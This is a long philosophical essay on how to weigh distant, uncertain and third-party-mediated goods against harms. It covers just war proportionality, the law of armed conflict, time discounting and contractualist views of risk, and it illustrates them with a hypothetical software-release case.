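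Her partial answer about bombing is that if it is permissible to kill the children with bomb fragments, war must add something that her principle leaves out. For instance, the unjust side may become morally responsible for harms that its victim has to cause in self-defence. But she raises the objection that bystanders would suffer serious harm for a benefit they never asked for. She also denies that a country may treat children in a neutral state as it treats children in the aggressor state. Patients who have nothing to do with the software company or the criminals are more like the neutral children.

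### Why the Oslo Accords would not have counted

Kamm's principle concerns the source of the *harm*. Hurka applies a similar distinction to the source of the *good*.

Hurka's example is the Gulf War of 1991. To drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the United States assembled a coalition of Western and Arab states, with Israel as an unofficial partner. The contacts between them helped lead to the Oslo Accords, which for a time seemed likely to bring peace between Israelis and Palestinians. Hurka agrees that preventing violence between them is the right kind of good, but he thinks a lasting peace would not have counted in the war's favour, because it would have come from building the coalition, which was only a means of freeing Kuwait.

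He contrasts this with the Iraq War of 2003. Iraq had been paying the families of Palestinian suicide bombers. If the war had ended the payments, and this had reduced the bombings and so encouraged a settlement, Hurka would have counted the settlement, because ending support for terrorism is a legitimate aim of war. *Proportionality and Necessity* tentatively generalizes from this contrast that some goods count when they are causally "downstream" from the just cause but not when they come only from the means. This rule would explain why preventing an oil shock by freeing conquered oilfields counts, while boosting the economy through arms production does not.

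This is consistent with Hurka's denial that remoteness matters, because a good's cause can matter even if its distance does not. He would count a war's success in deterring other wars a century from now. Such distant peace can count if it results from the defeat of an aggressor, even though peace next month does not count if it results from meetings between coalition diplomats.

Under this rule, the medical research in the software case would fail even if the cure arrived next week, because the research grows out of the tool's methods, and the tool is only a means of protecting hospitals and water plants. A much later good could pass if it results from the protection itself, such as the care a hospital provides over the following 20 years because the repairs prevented an attack from closing it permanently.

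However, the rule is hard to apply consistently. The coalition destroyed Iraqi tanks to free Kuwait, which also left Iraq less able to invade anyone else. Hurka counts that benefit because disarming an aggressor is a contributing cause. He leaves out the Oslo peace because nobody could have fought Iraq to bring peace to Palestine. But by his own account, nobody could have fought Iraq merely to disarm it either.

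Perhaps the difference is that Iraq's invasion made its forces liable to lose their weapons, but those forces were not responsible for the failure of Israelis and Palestinians to agree. That would explain why the Oslo peace could not justify killing Iraqi soldiers. Like the No Sense argument, however, this explanation would not apply to Iraqi civilians.

### Adding goods and adding harms

Kamm is willing to count some goods that lie outside the just cause, but only under certain conditions. Her main example, Outweighing Help the Aggressor, uses letters for the numbers of people, and it is easier to follow with figures. Suppose that a state's just cause would justify killing 100 enemy civilians as a side effect, and that two attacks would each achieve it:

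| | Civilians killed | Other enemy civilians saved |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 110 | 200 |
| Act 2 | 100 | 0 |

If Act 1 is the only way to win, the just cause alone does not justify the last ten deaths. As McMahan reads her, Kamm tentatively thinks the state may still go ahead, because the 200 people saved count against the extra ten deaths. If Act 2 is also possible, she thinks the state must choose it, even though the 200 will then die. She holds that goods can help justify harms that the just cause requires, but that a state may not add harms to gain more goods. She would say this even if killing ten people to save 200 would have been permissible as a separate operation.

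Kamm also requires that saving the 200 be a *condition* of the attack and not its *aim*. A condition is something without which one would not act, but it is not the purpose of acting. A nurse might take a job for the pay, for example, but turn it down if the hospital had no nursery for her child. McMahan doubts that this distinction matters here. He thinks that, if anything, intending to save people is better than merely insisting that they be saved as a by-product.

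He does find some truth in the asymmetry. When Act 1 is the only way to win, sparing the ten means giving up the just cause as well as the 200, so more is at stake. He also argues that a state which chooses Act 1 over Act 2 to save the 200 would be using the deaths of the ten as a means, which is harder to justify than causing them as a side effect. This second argument depends on how Act 1 saves the 200. Suppose that Act 1 uses a bigger bomb, whose noise scares off a militia that was about to kill them. The deaths of the ten then don't help save the 200, since the militia would flee even if the ten escaped.

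Even if the ten deaths are a means, McMahan thinks saving 200 people may be enough to justify them. The just cause would then fully justify 100 deaths, and saving the 200 would fully justify the ten. He argues that if the state could permissibly have caused these harms by two separate attacks, it may cause them by one, provided that the single attack has all the good effects of the two and no additional bad effects.

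This *additive* approach seems right, and it is stricter than comparing totals. Suppose that Act 1 killed 150 civilians instead of 110. It would still save more people than it killed, but saving the 200 would have to justify 50 extra deaths. That is four lives saved per extra death, which is too few if the required ratio is five to one.

The same disagreement could arise over a weaker version of the company's tool. This version would allow all the repairs, so it would still save 30 people, but it would be useless for medical research, and criminals would kill six people with it instead of ten. At a ratio of five lives saved to one death, the repairs exactly justify the six deaths. The full version would cause four more deaths but also allow the research, which is expected to save 100 lives. If the research counts at full weight, it saves 25 lives for each extra death, and on McMahan's approach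 the company may publish the full version. If Kamm's asymmetry applies outside war, the company must publish the weaker one.

If no weaker version exists, the asymmetry is more favorable to the research. Leaving aside the principle of permissible harm, the research could help to justify the last four deaths if the repairs could not be made without those deaths and the research was not the directors' aim.

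### Harms that other people choose to do

So far the ten deaths have counted as the company's doing, but criminals will carry out the attacks. Hurka sets out a range of views about harms that depend on someone else's wrongful choice.

On one extreme view, the wrongdoer's choice removes all responsibility from anyone who acted earlier. Hurka finds this very hard to accept. Since an enemy who resists a just war acts wrongly, the view would let the side with the just cause ignore every death that followed from the resistance. It also implies that NATO would have done nothing objectionable if it had fought to free Czechoslovakia in 1968, knowing that the result would be nuclear war. On the opposite view, all the deaths count in full, whoever else contributed to them. Hurka thinks this may be correct, but he questions whether a war that provokes suicide bombers should be held fully accountable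 for the bombers' own deaths, or for the deaths of civilians who volunteer to act as human shields for a military target.

Cases are more contested when soldiers give shields no choice, by hiding among them or putting weapons in their neighbourhoods. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids this but also provides that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties. Paul Ramsey, writing about Vietnam, held the guerrillas who hid among peasants responsible for endangering them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American artillery commander firing on Nasiriyah blamed any civilian deaths on the Iraqi soldiers who had retreated into the city.

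The economic sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War raise the same problem. Critics blamed them for the deaths of 500,000 children, a disputed figure. Defenders answered that Saddam Hussein could have prevented many of the deaths by making fuller use of the United Nations' oil-for-food programme, and all of them by openly giving up his pursuit of weapons of mass destruction.

Hurka describes several positions between the extremes. One gives less weight to every harm that depends on another person's wrongdoing. A narrower one gives less weight only to harms that depend on the victim's own choice, as with voluntary shields and suicide bombers. A third also gives less weight to harms when someone else's choice affects only how much harm the act does, without starting a new harmful process. This covers involuntary shields and the sanctions, but not the nuclear war over Czechoslovakia, which the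 Soviet Union would have started by its own military response.

The choice between these views can decide the software case even without the medical research. The table assumes that reduced weight means half weight, and that the company must save five people for each death.

| When another's wrongdoing reduces the weight of a harm | The ten deaths count as | Lives the company must save | Are the 30 from repairs enough? |
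|---|---|---|---|
| Always, to nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Always, to half | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| Only if the victim made the choice | 10 | 50 | No |
| Also if the choice affects only the amount of harm | 10 | 50 | No |
| Never | 10 | 50 | No |

The narrower positions don't help the company, because the patients made no choice and an attack on a hospital is a new harmful process.

Hurka leaves the matter unresolved because he finds no abstract argument or judgment about cases that settles it. *Proportionality and Necessity* adds that responsibility need not be a fixed quantity divided among people, because a harm can be wholly one person's fault and also wholly another's. The criminals' full guilt therefore does not by itself reduce the company's. One could still argue that people should not gain moral protection from their own bad character. An enemy would gain it if others had to give up attacking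 him because he was wicked enough to respond with atrocities. The objection to this argument is that an act that will kill civilians will kill them whether or not we approve of the reason.

Foot argues that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to stop others from injuring them, so a murderer cannot make it our duty to kill one person by promising to kill two if we refuse. This difference might help the company if it merely failed to stop the criminals, but it does more than that. Foot also distinguishes failing to prevent something from *enabling* it, as when someone pulls out a plug and lets the water flow, and publishing the tool looks more like enabling.

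The company's position also differs from that of a country under attack. Hurka thinks such a country may defend itself even if it knows its success will set off an arms race and a war between its neighbours. He thinks the prospect of further violence is a much stronger objection when an outsider decides to intervene.

### Goods that other people choose to do

If the company gives the deaths less weight because criminals choose to cause them, it may seem bound to give the repairs and the research less weight too, since they also depend on other people's choices.

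Whether the lives saved must also be discounted depends on the reason for discounting the deaths. If the reason is that any free choice weakens the connection between an act and its results, it applies to both, since a scientist chooses as freely as a criminal. The same is true if the reason is that other people are unpredictable, although the estimates of ten deaths and 130 lives already allow for that. But if the reason is that the criminals' choices are *wrong*, only the deaths should be discounted. Hurka's position is of this last kind. He takes seriously the idea that an enemy's wrongdoing reduces the weight of a harm, but he counts peace as a benefit even when it depends on other governments' good decisions.

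So discounting only the harms is consistent, but it is hard to defend when the victims are bystanders. If a terrorist complains that our policy will provoke him into blowing himself up, we can fairly reply that bad character should not protect people, but that is a poor reply to the people standing next to him. The patients on ventilators have not misbehaved, and they gain nothing from the criminals' bad character.

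In the software case, all the harms and nearly all the benefits come about through other people's actions. The table shows how many lives the company saves for each death under different discounts.

| Weight of deaths | Weight of lives saved | Repairs only | Repairs and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 3 | 13 |
| Half | Half | 3 | 13 |
| Half | Full | 6 | 26 |
| Full | Half | 1.5 | 6.5 |

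Discounting the deaths and the lives saved equally doesn't change the ratios. To justify publication by the repairs alone under a five-to-one standard, the directors would have to count each death at no more than three fifths of its full weight and each life saved in full.

A critic might instead discount the benefits, on the ground that the company has a strict duty not to arm criminals and only a weaker duty to help scientists. But halving their weight still leaves 6.5 lives saved for each death. To block publication on this ground alone, the critic would have to give a life less than about two fifths of its full weight whenever saving it depends on someone else's choice. The same discount would apply to the lives that hospital technicians save this year by repairing their own machines.

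## Does it matter how far off or uncertain the good is?

The law of armed conflict comes closer to ruling out distant goods than any of the philosophers discussed so far. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive "in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In a 1987 commentary quoted in Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the Red Cross's lawyers took this phrase to mean that the advantage should be "substantial and relatively close". They wrote that advantages that are "hardly perceptible" and "those which appear only in the long term should be disregarded".

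The treaty does not mention the long term, and states have interpreted it more broadly. Ten of them, including Britain, France and Germany, declared on ratifying the Protocol that they would consider the advantage of the attack as a whole, not just of its separate parts. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, for example, the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around the Pas de Calais, mainly to make the Germans expect an invasion there. Most of the advantage from those raids came later, in Normandy.

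Nobody has settled how large "the attack as a whole" may be. One writer would include the entire military campaign, while others insist on a limited operation. Without some limit, a commander could count a share of final victory as a benefit of every raid, and victory can seem to outweigh any number of civilian deaths.

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, refers to the "concrete and direct *overall* military advantage". An official footnote adds that the advantage need not be close to the target in time or place. Some lawyers conclude that this wider view applies in the law generally. While states were negotiating the Statute, the Red Cross maintained that "overall" changed nothing. The Statute punishes only harm that is "clearly" excessive, so an attack can be unlawful without being a war crime.

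Gisel's report describes a 2016 meeting in Quebec where about 20 experts, convened by the Red Cross and Université Laval, disagreed about what makes an advantage "direct". One proposed that the attack must produce it in a single causal step. Several others found this too mechanical, and thought it enough that the attack itself brings the advantage about. On timing, one expert wanted the advantage to appear in the short run. Others replied that destroying an enemy's weapon is a direct advantage even if the enemy was saving it for later in the war. On that reading, whether an advantage is direct depends on how the attack causes it, and a long delay is a sign that the causal chain may be long too.

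### Harms that appear later

The experts also discussed a command post in the middle of a city. Bombing it would kill too many civilians, but the attackers could cut off its electricity by destroying a power station on the outskirts. The station also supplies homes, hospitals and a water treatment plant. The experts generally agreed that the attackers must count the injuries and deaths that follow when the hospitals and the water plant lose power.

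Deaths from damaged infrastructure can outnumber those from the bombs. Hurka estimates that the 1991 bombing of Iraq initially killed around 2,000 civilians, and says that many more died later, especially because of damage to water filtration plants. In 2003 the American-led coalition hit switching stations instead of power stations because switching stations are easier to repair.

How far ahead a commander must look is disputed. The international lawyer Christopher Greenwood argued that an army dropping cluster bombs need not consider the danger from unexploded bomblets beyond the hours immediately after the attack, because later deaths depend on when civilians return and who clears the ground, which nobody can assess at the time. Several of the Quebec experts disagreed. The treaty requires the advantage to be direct, but not the harm, so a commander who expects civilian deaths must count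 them, however late they occur.

Opinion has moved towards this second view. The Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* describes a shift away from counting only damage around the point of impact, and Robinson and Nohle (2017), in *Proportionality and precautions in attack*, report a growing consensus that armies must consider any later effects they can reasonably foresee. There are still limits. One expert in Quebec imagined that sinking ships in the Strait of Hormuz raised the price of oil, which led poor countries to cut their bread subsidies and more people to die of malnutrition. He thought a naval commander did not have to count those deaths.

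### Why late harms might count when late advantages do not

If the law counts late harms but not late advantages, it treats the two unequally, and the treaty's wording gives no reason for the difference. A child's death from dirty water six months after a raid is no less real than a death in the blast, and the same is true of saving a child's life six months later rather than today.

The best explanation for excluding long-term benefits is that commanders have to apply the rule to their own attacks, often in a hurry, and have every reason to believe those attacks will do good in the long term. The rule also has to bind both sides, and each usually thinks its own victory will make the world better. If long-term benefits counted, both could use them to excuse almost anything. Because the rule is meant to protect civilians, overestimating long-term benefits is a worse error than overestimating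 long-term harms, since it leads an army to kill people for nothing rather than to hold back too often.

These reasons support a cautious rule, but they do not imply that a good matters less because it comes later. Hurka points out that military advantage can justify killing civilians only because of the further goods it leads to. Nobody would think a captured hill worth a child's life if holding it did not help win the war, or if winning did not protect anyone. Under the law, a commander weighs the military advantage of taking the hill but not the value of winning the war. Hurka thinks this is probably the best legal rule, but he does not think morality works the same way.

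Hurka sets no moral limit on how remote a good may be. He would count the deterrence of wars a century from now, and also the fact that a country's people still govern themselves a century after a successful defence. He thinks a war that *really* would end all war would have an enormous amount in its favour. That last example is easy to accept because "really" assumes that the war would succeed. Supporters of the First World War promised that it would end war, and it did not. Hurka's examples are good evidence that delay alone does not make a good worthless, but we cannot learn from them how far to trust a promise about the next century.

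McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, counts some goods that are even more remote. He allows that a just cause may include stopping a policy that would greatly lower the quality of life in the future, even if the policy would make nobody worse off. This can happen because a large policy affects which people meet and have children, so the people living badly under it would never have been born without it.

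### Imminence and preventive war

Those who deny that distant goods can justify harm may appeal to the rule that force is permissible only against an imminent attack. A man who learns that his neighbour plans to kill him next month should go to the police rather than shoot the neighbour. A similar distinction separates pre-emptive war, which responds to an imminent attack, from preventive war, which responds to a threat that may develop later.

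This rule limits when force may start, not which goods count in its favour. On Hurka's view, the prospect of future Iraqi aggression could not justify the Osirak raid, but preventing such future aggression counted in favour of the Gulf War once Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

Two invented cases separate the timing of an attack from the timing of the good that comes from stopping it. In one, a poisoner is about to inject her victim with a drug that will kill him in 20 years. The attack is imminent although the death is not, and the victim may obviously fight her off. In the other, a captor will kill his prisoner in a month, but today is the last day anyone can reach the cell. It is hard to see why the rescuers should wait and lose their only chance to act.

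The usual reasons for requiring a threat to be imminent are that a would-be attacker may change his mind, that the police may stop him, and that he may not yet have done anything to make himself liable. None of these implies that saving a life in 20 years is less valuable than saving one today. The first two matter because they affect whether force is necessary.

The poisoner's victim does lose less than someone facing death tonight, because he lives another 20 years even if she poisons him. If fighting her off endangered a bystander, his smaller loss might affect whether doing so was proportionate. But his loss would count for less because he loses fewer years of life, not because the loss is delayed. The patients whom the medical research might save in the software case would lose as much by dying in 20 years as similar patients would lose by dying now.

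### Past deaths and future goods

Time also affects proportionality when a war has already killed people. Uzan (2020) imagines a country fighting a war to save 50,000 innocent people. Suppose it may kill up to one bystander for every five people it saves, or 10,000 in all. The war has already killed 10,000 bystanders, and the 50,000 are still in danger. Finishing the war would save them but kill 2,000 more bystanders. On what Uzan calls the Quota view, the country must stop because it has already reached the limit of 10,000.

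McMahan, in *Proportionality and Time* (2015), argues that proportionality depends entirely on future harms and benefits, so the country should compare the 2,000 future deaths with the 50,000 people it can still save. It should generally ignore the deaths that have already happened, though he allows a possible exception for past losses that achieving the just cause would partly redeem.

McMahan's distinction between past and future gives no reason to favour the near future over the far future. But a prospective test has an awkward result when the good is repeatedly delayed. Leaving the repairs aside, suppose that the software company publishes its tool, ten people die, and the researchers then find that they need a second, equally dangerous tool for the same 1% chance of a treatment. The second release would again exchange ten deaths for 100 expected lives, so it passes the five-to-one test.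 If they then need a third tool, its release passes too. After three releases, 30 people have died for 100 expected lives, which at five to one could have justified only 20 deaths.

A nearby good is harder to reuse in this way, because it soon arrives or doesn't. McMahan can reply that past failures are evidence, even though past deaths do not count. After two tools have failed to deliver what the researchers expected, the directors should doubt that the chance is still 1%.

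### Discounting for time

Someone who accepts that late goods count may still want to give them less weight, usually by reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a yearly rate *r*, 100 lives saved in 20 years count as 100 ÷ (1 + *r*)²⁰ lives saved now. The table applies this formula to the medical research, where 50 lives saved are again needed to offset the ten deaths.

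| Yearly discount rate | Research counts as | Total with 30 from repairs | Reaches 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 130 | Yes |
| 3% | 55 | 85 | Yes |
| 5% | 38 | 68 | Yes |
| About 8.4% | 20 | 50 | Just |
| About 12.2% | 10 | 40 | No |

The discount rate would have to be about 12.2% a year for the 100 expected lives to shrink to ten, the number of people the attacks kill. No ordinary rate would reduce them to zero. Discounting has a much stronger effect over a century. At 5% a year, preventing a million deaths 100 years from now counts the same as preventing about 7,600 today. A very large good therefore still counts after a century of discounting, though a small one practically disappears.

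Economists discount future money because money in hand can earn interest and because people who will be richer will need it less. Neither reason obviously applies to a patient's life. A discount on lives would also have to apply to deaths. At 12.2% a year, the death of a child killed by an unexploded bomblet in 20 years would count a tenth as much as a child's death today, and an army could make its attacks more proportionate by using fuses that delay the explosions for years. A critic could avoid this by discounting late benefits but not late harms, as the law roughly does, but then the delay alone would not explain why the benefits count for less.

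### Discounting for uncertainty

The odds are a better reason for doubting the research than the delay is. McMahan notes that "the amount of harm a war would prevent" can mean several different things. Applied to the research, they give very different numbers:

| Meaning of "lives saved" | Lives |
|---|---|
| The most likely number | 0 |
| The number the researchers hope to save | 10,000 |
| The average, weighted by probability | 100 |
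| The number actually saved | 0 or 10,000 |

A critic who says the research will save nobody is using the most likely number. As a general method, this would be disastrous, because it would count an act with a 40% chance of killing 1,000 bystanders as harmless. The hoped-for number errs in the other direction by ignoring the odds. The number actually saved may matter when people look back in 20 years, but the directors cannot use it now. That leaves the average as the most sensible starting point, although other considerations may matter too.

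Some of the experts in Quebec reasoned in the same way about attacks. A 50% chance that an enemy commander is in a building adds to the expected advantage of bombing it, but less than certainty would. One suggestion at the meeting was that no advantage counts, however large, if its probability is below some level, so an army could not justify killing civilians by pointing to a tiny chance of ending the war.

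If that minimum is above 1%, the medical research is excluded. But the result depends on how we group the acts. Suppose 100 companies each publish a different tool, and each tool kills ten people and has an independent 1% chance of leading to a treatment that saves 10,000. None of the possible treatments counts if we judge each release separately, but the releases together have a 63% chance of leading to at least one treatment and save 10,000 lives on average, against 1,000 deaths. States face the same problem when they decide how much fighting to count as one attack. A minimum probability therefore requires a rule about which acts to judge together. Otherwise, a firm could pass the test by presenting its release as part of an industry-wide programme.

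### Unreliable forecasts, biased forecasters and waiting

A more practical reason to ignore distant goods is that forecasts of them are unreliable. The directors' 1% might really be 0.1%, which would leave only ten expected lives. But it might also be 3%, and if the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the average already allows for the error. Some errors also would not change the decision. The research needs to add only 20 expected lives to bring the total to 50, so the chance of a treatment could be as low as 0.2%.

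The reliability of a forecast depends on experience as well as distance. One of the Quebec experts observed that even if nobody could fully foresee what the power cuts of 1991 would do to Iraqi civilians, armies in later wars could no longer call such effects hypothetical. A forecast about a familiar process 20 years ahead may be more reliable than one about how an enemy government will react next week. This supports ignoring predictions that have no track record, including many about distant goods.

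The more serious worry is that the directors will tend to overestimate the good, because they want to publish and will profit if they do. The British military manual warns commanders against relying on a "pious hope" of improvement in the long term, and company directors can make the same mistake. Overestimating distant goods is especially convenient for them because nobody can prove them wrong for years. A regulator who found that such estimates were usually ten times too high would count the research as saving ten lives, which would be too few to justify publication.

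But the regulator would be correcting the estimate, not giving the patients' lives less weight. If a panel with nothing to gain also arrived at 1%, the regulator would have no reason to correct it. Exclusion may still be a good working rule where nobody can check the estimates and most of them are inflated, but it will sometimes stop a release that would have saved far more people than it killed.

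The last practical ground is that a good that is 20 years away usually leaves time to find a safer way of achieving it. The original software case assumes that no safer way exists. Suppose instead that the company could give the tool privately to hospitals and water plants now and publish it in a year, when they had repaired most of the weaknesses. The repairs would still save 30 people, and publication would kill one person instead of ten. If the treatment ever came, it would come a year later, and 500 of the 10,000 patients would die in the meantime. Allowing for the chance that the treatment never comes, the delay would add five expected deaths.

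*Proportionality and Necessity* treats necessity as a comparison of net effects, and on a plain count waiting wins:

| | Repairs | Research | Deaths | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 30 | 100 | 10 | 120 |
| Wait a year | 30 | 95 | 1 | 124 |

The research still counts fully, and the company should wait because it can get nearly all the benefit with much less harm. If 1,000 patients were lost to the delay instead of 500, waiting would save only 119 and a simple count would favour publishing now. The company also cannot be required to wait forever. Michael Walzer objected to a literal rule of last resort in war because there is always another diplomatic note to send. Hurka answers that we should assess the alternatives as we assess war itself, by what they are likely to achieve and how much harm will follow if they fail.

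### Long-term goods and the war in Gaza

In a 2024 article, McMahan argued that Israel's invasion of Gaza was disproportionate and unnecessary. Lucas replies in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza* (2025) that McMahan reaches this conclusion partly by leaving out longer-term goods.

Lucas reports a calculation in which McMahan supposes that soldiers may kill five civilians on the other side, as a side effect, for each of their own civilians they save, although McMahan thinks the argument for this is flawed. He also assumes that Israeli forces had killed no more than 24,000 innocent civilians. Even on these assumptions, the invasion would have been proportionate only if it prevented Hamas from killing 4,800 Israeli civilians. Hamas killed 695 Israeli civilians in the attack of 7 October 2023.

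Lucas objects that lives saved are not the only benefit of a war. He would also consider deterrence, long-term security, the prevention of later atrocities, and relief for Gazans from Hamas's rule. He puts particular weight on sovereignty. If Israel had evacuated everyone near the border and Hamas had merely occupied the empty land, he thinks Israel could still have fought to recover it, even at some cost to innocent Gazans. He adds that none of these goods gives a state an unconditional licence.

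McMahan did address deterrence. In the passages Lucas quotes, he argues that the killing in Gaza "provoked rather than prevented" Israel's conflicts with Hezbollah and Iran. He also objects that using civilian deaths and the destruction of Gaza to frighten others is terrorism, because the civilians are not responsible for what those others do. Lucas answers that McMahan ignores research on deterrence and the ties between Iran, Hamas and Hezbollah. He says that Israel restored its deterrent through precise operations that killed few or no civilians, such as the 2024 attacks on electronic devices in Lebanon and the killing of senior Hamas and Hezbollah leaders.

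McMahan's terrorism objection applies if the sight of ruined cities deters other groups, but not if they hold back because they have seen Hamas lose its fighters and leaders, since civilian deaths are then not the means of deterring them. Lucas's examples do little to help the case for the invasion, because deterrence that came from separate and far less destructive operations cannot justify the civilian deaths in Gaza.

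Lucas has a stronger point about sovereignty, which a count of lives leaves out. But the size of the gap matters. On McMahan's figures, the invasion would have had to prevent nearly seven attacks as deadly to Israeli civilians as the 7 October attack, or achieve other goods important enough to make up the difference. At the stricter ratio of five people saved for each bystander killed, it would have had to save 120,000 people.

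Neither writer rejects a good simply because it lies in the future. McMahan's calculation counts 4,800 people whom Hamas would otherwise have gone on to kill. The two disagree about which goods count besides lives, and about whether the invasion made Israel safer. Long-term effects can also count against a war. In one scenario put to the experts in Quebec, a strike on an enemy commander in a taxi led relatives of the dead passengers to join the enemy. If the invasion of Gaza has produced new fighters in the same way, that effect makes it harder to justify.

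## Is risking harm to bystanders judged like harming them?

So far this report has treated the ten deaths in the software case like ten killings, although ten is only an estimate and nobody can know beforehand who will die. When the directors decide, many patients and townspeople each face a small chance of death, and nearly all of them will be unharmed. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes publication easier to justify.

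Suppose that a disease in the water supply will kill 40 of a city's 8 million residents this year, and nobody can tell which 40. The city can stop the disease in any one of three ways:

- *Tunnel.* The city pumps disinfecting gas through an old tunnel where eight people are trapped. Everyone knows their names, and all eight die.
- *Additive.* The city puts a chemical in the drinking water, which gives each resident an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction.
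- *Gas cloud.* The city starts up an old treatment plant that has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a gas that kills all 8 million residents.

Each act saves 40 people at a cost of eight expected deaths, which is exactly five to one. In other respects they differ a great deal:

| | Tunnel | Additive | Gas cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that somebody dies | 100% | 99.97% | 0.0001% |
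| Highest risk to any known person | 100% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Professional risk analysts would treat the three acts alike. Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that they usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. A utilitarian would agree, at least if losing a whole city at once is no worse than losing the same number of people separately. Governments don't usually behave this way. Hansson notes that societies pay much more per life to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the deaths of people nobody can identify. He finds the difference hard to defend, since people seem to suffer just as much in either case.

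Anyone who thinks it matters whether somebody will die should group the additive with the tunnel, while those who think it matters how much risk each known person faces should group it with the gas cloud.

### A right against risk

The eight people in the tunnel have a right not to be killed. It is harder to say whether the other residents have a right against a one-in-a-million chance of death. If people had a right against every risk, each resident could veto the additive, and even the lorry that delivers it, since any lorry might run somebody over. If the right applied only above some probability, such as one in 10,000, the city could expose everyone to a risk just below that level, and about 800 people would die without the city infringing anyone's right. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, cites Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) among the works that point out how hard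 this line is to draw, and adds that attempts to draw it are still only sketches.

On another approach, whether an act violates someone's rights depends on what actually happens. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, cites Judith Thomson for the view that killing an innocent person violates his right to life equally whether his death was likely or not. This explains what is wrong with the additive once somebody has died of it, but it doesn't tell the city what to do beforehand. And if the old treatment plant runs safely, then on this view the city has violated nobody's right to life by putting 8 million people at risk. Objecting to the risk itself requires a separate right against risk, which Thomson and others have discussed.

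### Comparing one person's complaint with another's

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that no one could reasonably reject, and no line between permissible and impermissible acts is fixed in advance. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint on each side instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses.

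*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells an example of Scanlon's in which a worker called Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. This would annoy millions of viewers, and their annoyance might add up to more than Jones's pain. But no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his, so we should rescue him however many people are watching.

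On this view, no amount of revenue can justify the deaths in the software case, and neither can tiny improvements in billions of future lives. This reasoning does not rule out the medical research, which would save lives. Some philosophers, including Kamm, allow us to add up complaints of similar seriousness, so that 40 deaths can outweigh eight even though no number of headaches can outweigh one death.

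Contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare when the harm is only a risk. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects before the act, so each resident's complaint against the additive is about a one-in-a-million chance of death, the sort of risk people run when they cross a road. *Ex post* contractualists look at the people who end up harmed. The additive will almost certainly kill someone, and that person loses as much as anyone in the tunnel.

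### Frick's vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main case, in which a virus will kill one million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
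- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, and we already know who they are.

Vaccines 2 and 3 are each expected to lead to about 1,000 deaths. Frick would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, but Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3.

His argument for Vaccine 2 begins with one child, Ann. Suppose we care only about her, and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 to her on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain, and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average, so we should choose Vaccine 2. The same reasoning applies to every other child. If Ann dies, we can honestly tell her parents that we did what was best for her, given what we knew, but we could not say that to the parents of a child we already knew Vaccine 3 would not save.

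An *ex post* contractualist would choose Vaccine 1 over either alternative, because with Vaccine 2 some child will almost certainly die, and her death is worse than any other child's paralysis. Frick's argument seems stronger here, because it would be strange to paralyse a million children when every parent, thinking only of their own child, would prefer Vaccine 2.

The same argument supports the additive and the gas cloud. Without treatment, each resident has a five-in-a-million chance of dying from the disease, and either act reduces this to one in a million. The argument does not support the tunnel, where eight people face certain death for the sake of residents who each face a tiny risk. Even if the disease were going to kill 80,000 people, each resident's risk would be only 1%, which gives them a much weaker complaint than someone facing certain death. So the *ex ante* view strongly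 favours known people over unknown ones. This makes it harder to justify harm by appealing to distant goods, because we seldom know who will receive them.

### The *ex post* reply

Rüger objects that knowing who will die should not matter this much. He imagines a version of Vaccine 3 in which we have tested every child and found exactly 1,000 whom the vaccine cannot save, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of who they are. Each child's prospects are now the same as with Vaccine 2, so Frick's view permits us to give the vaccine. If we recovered the record before giving it, Frick's view would forbid its use, although nothing about the vaccine or the children would have changed.

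In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. We must let him shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving the people in them slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage can expect about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the *ex ante* view we should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why hiding who is in which box should make it right to kill one person to spare 25 others minor injuries. He thinks Frick allows small benefits to be added up but doesn't admit it.

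Steuwer tries to save the *ex ante* view by changing whose prospects count. If a hidden gene already determines which children Vaccine 3 will fail, then the children with the gene are particular people who face certain death, even though nobody knows who they are. Their complaints therefore count in full. Everybody has a small complaint only when the outcome is truly a matter of chance, as with a fair roulette wheel. Steuwer calls this *objective ex ante* contractualism, and it gives the answer Rüger wants about the lost record and the opaque boxes.

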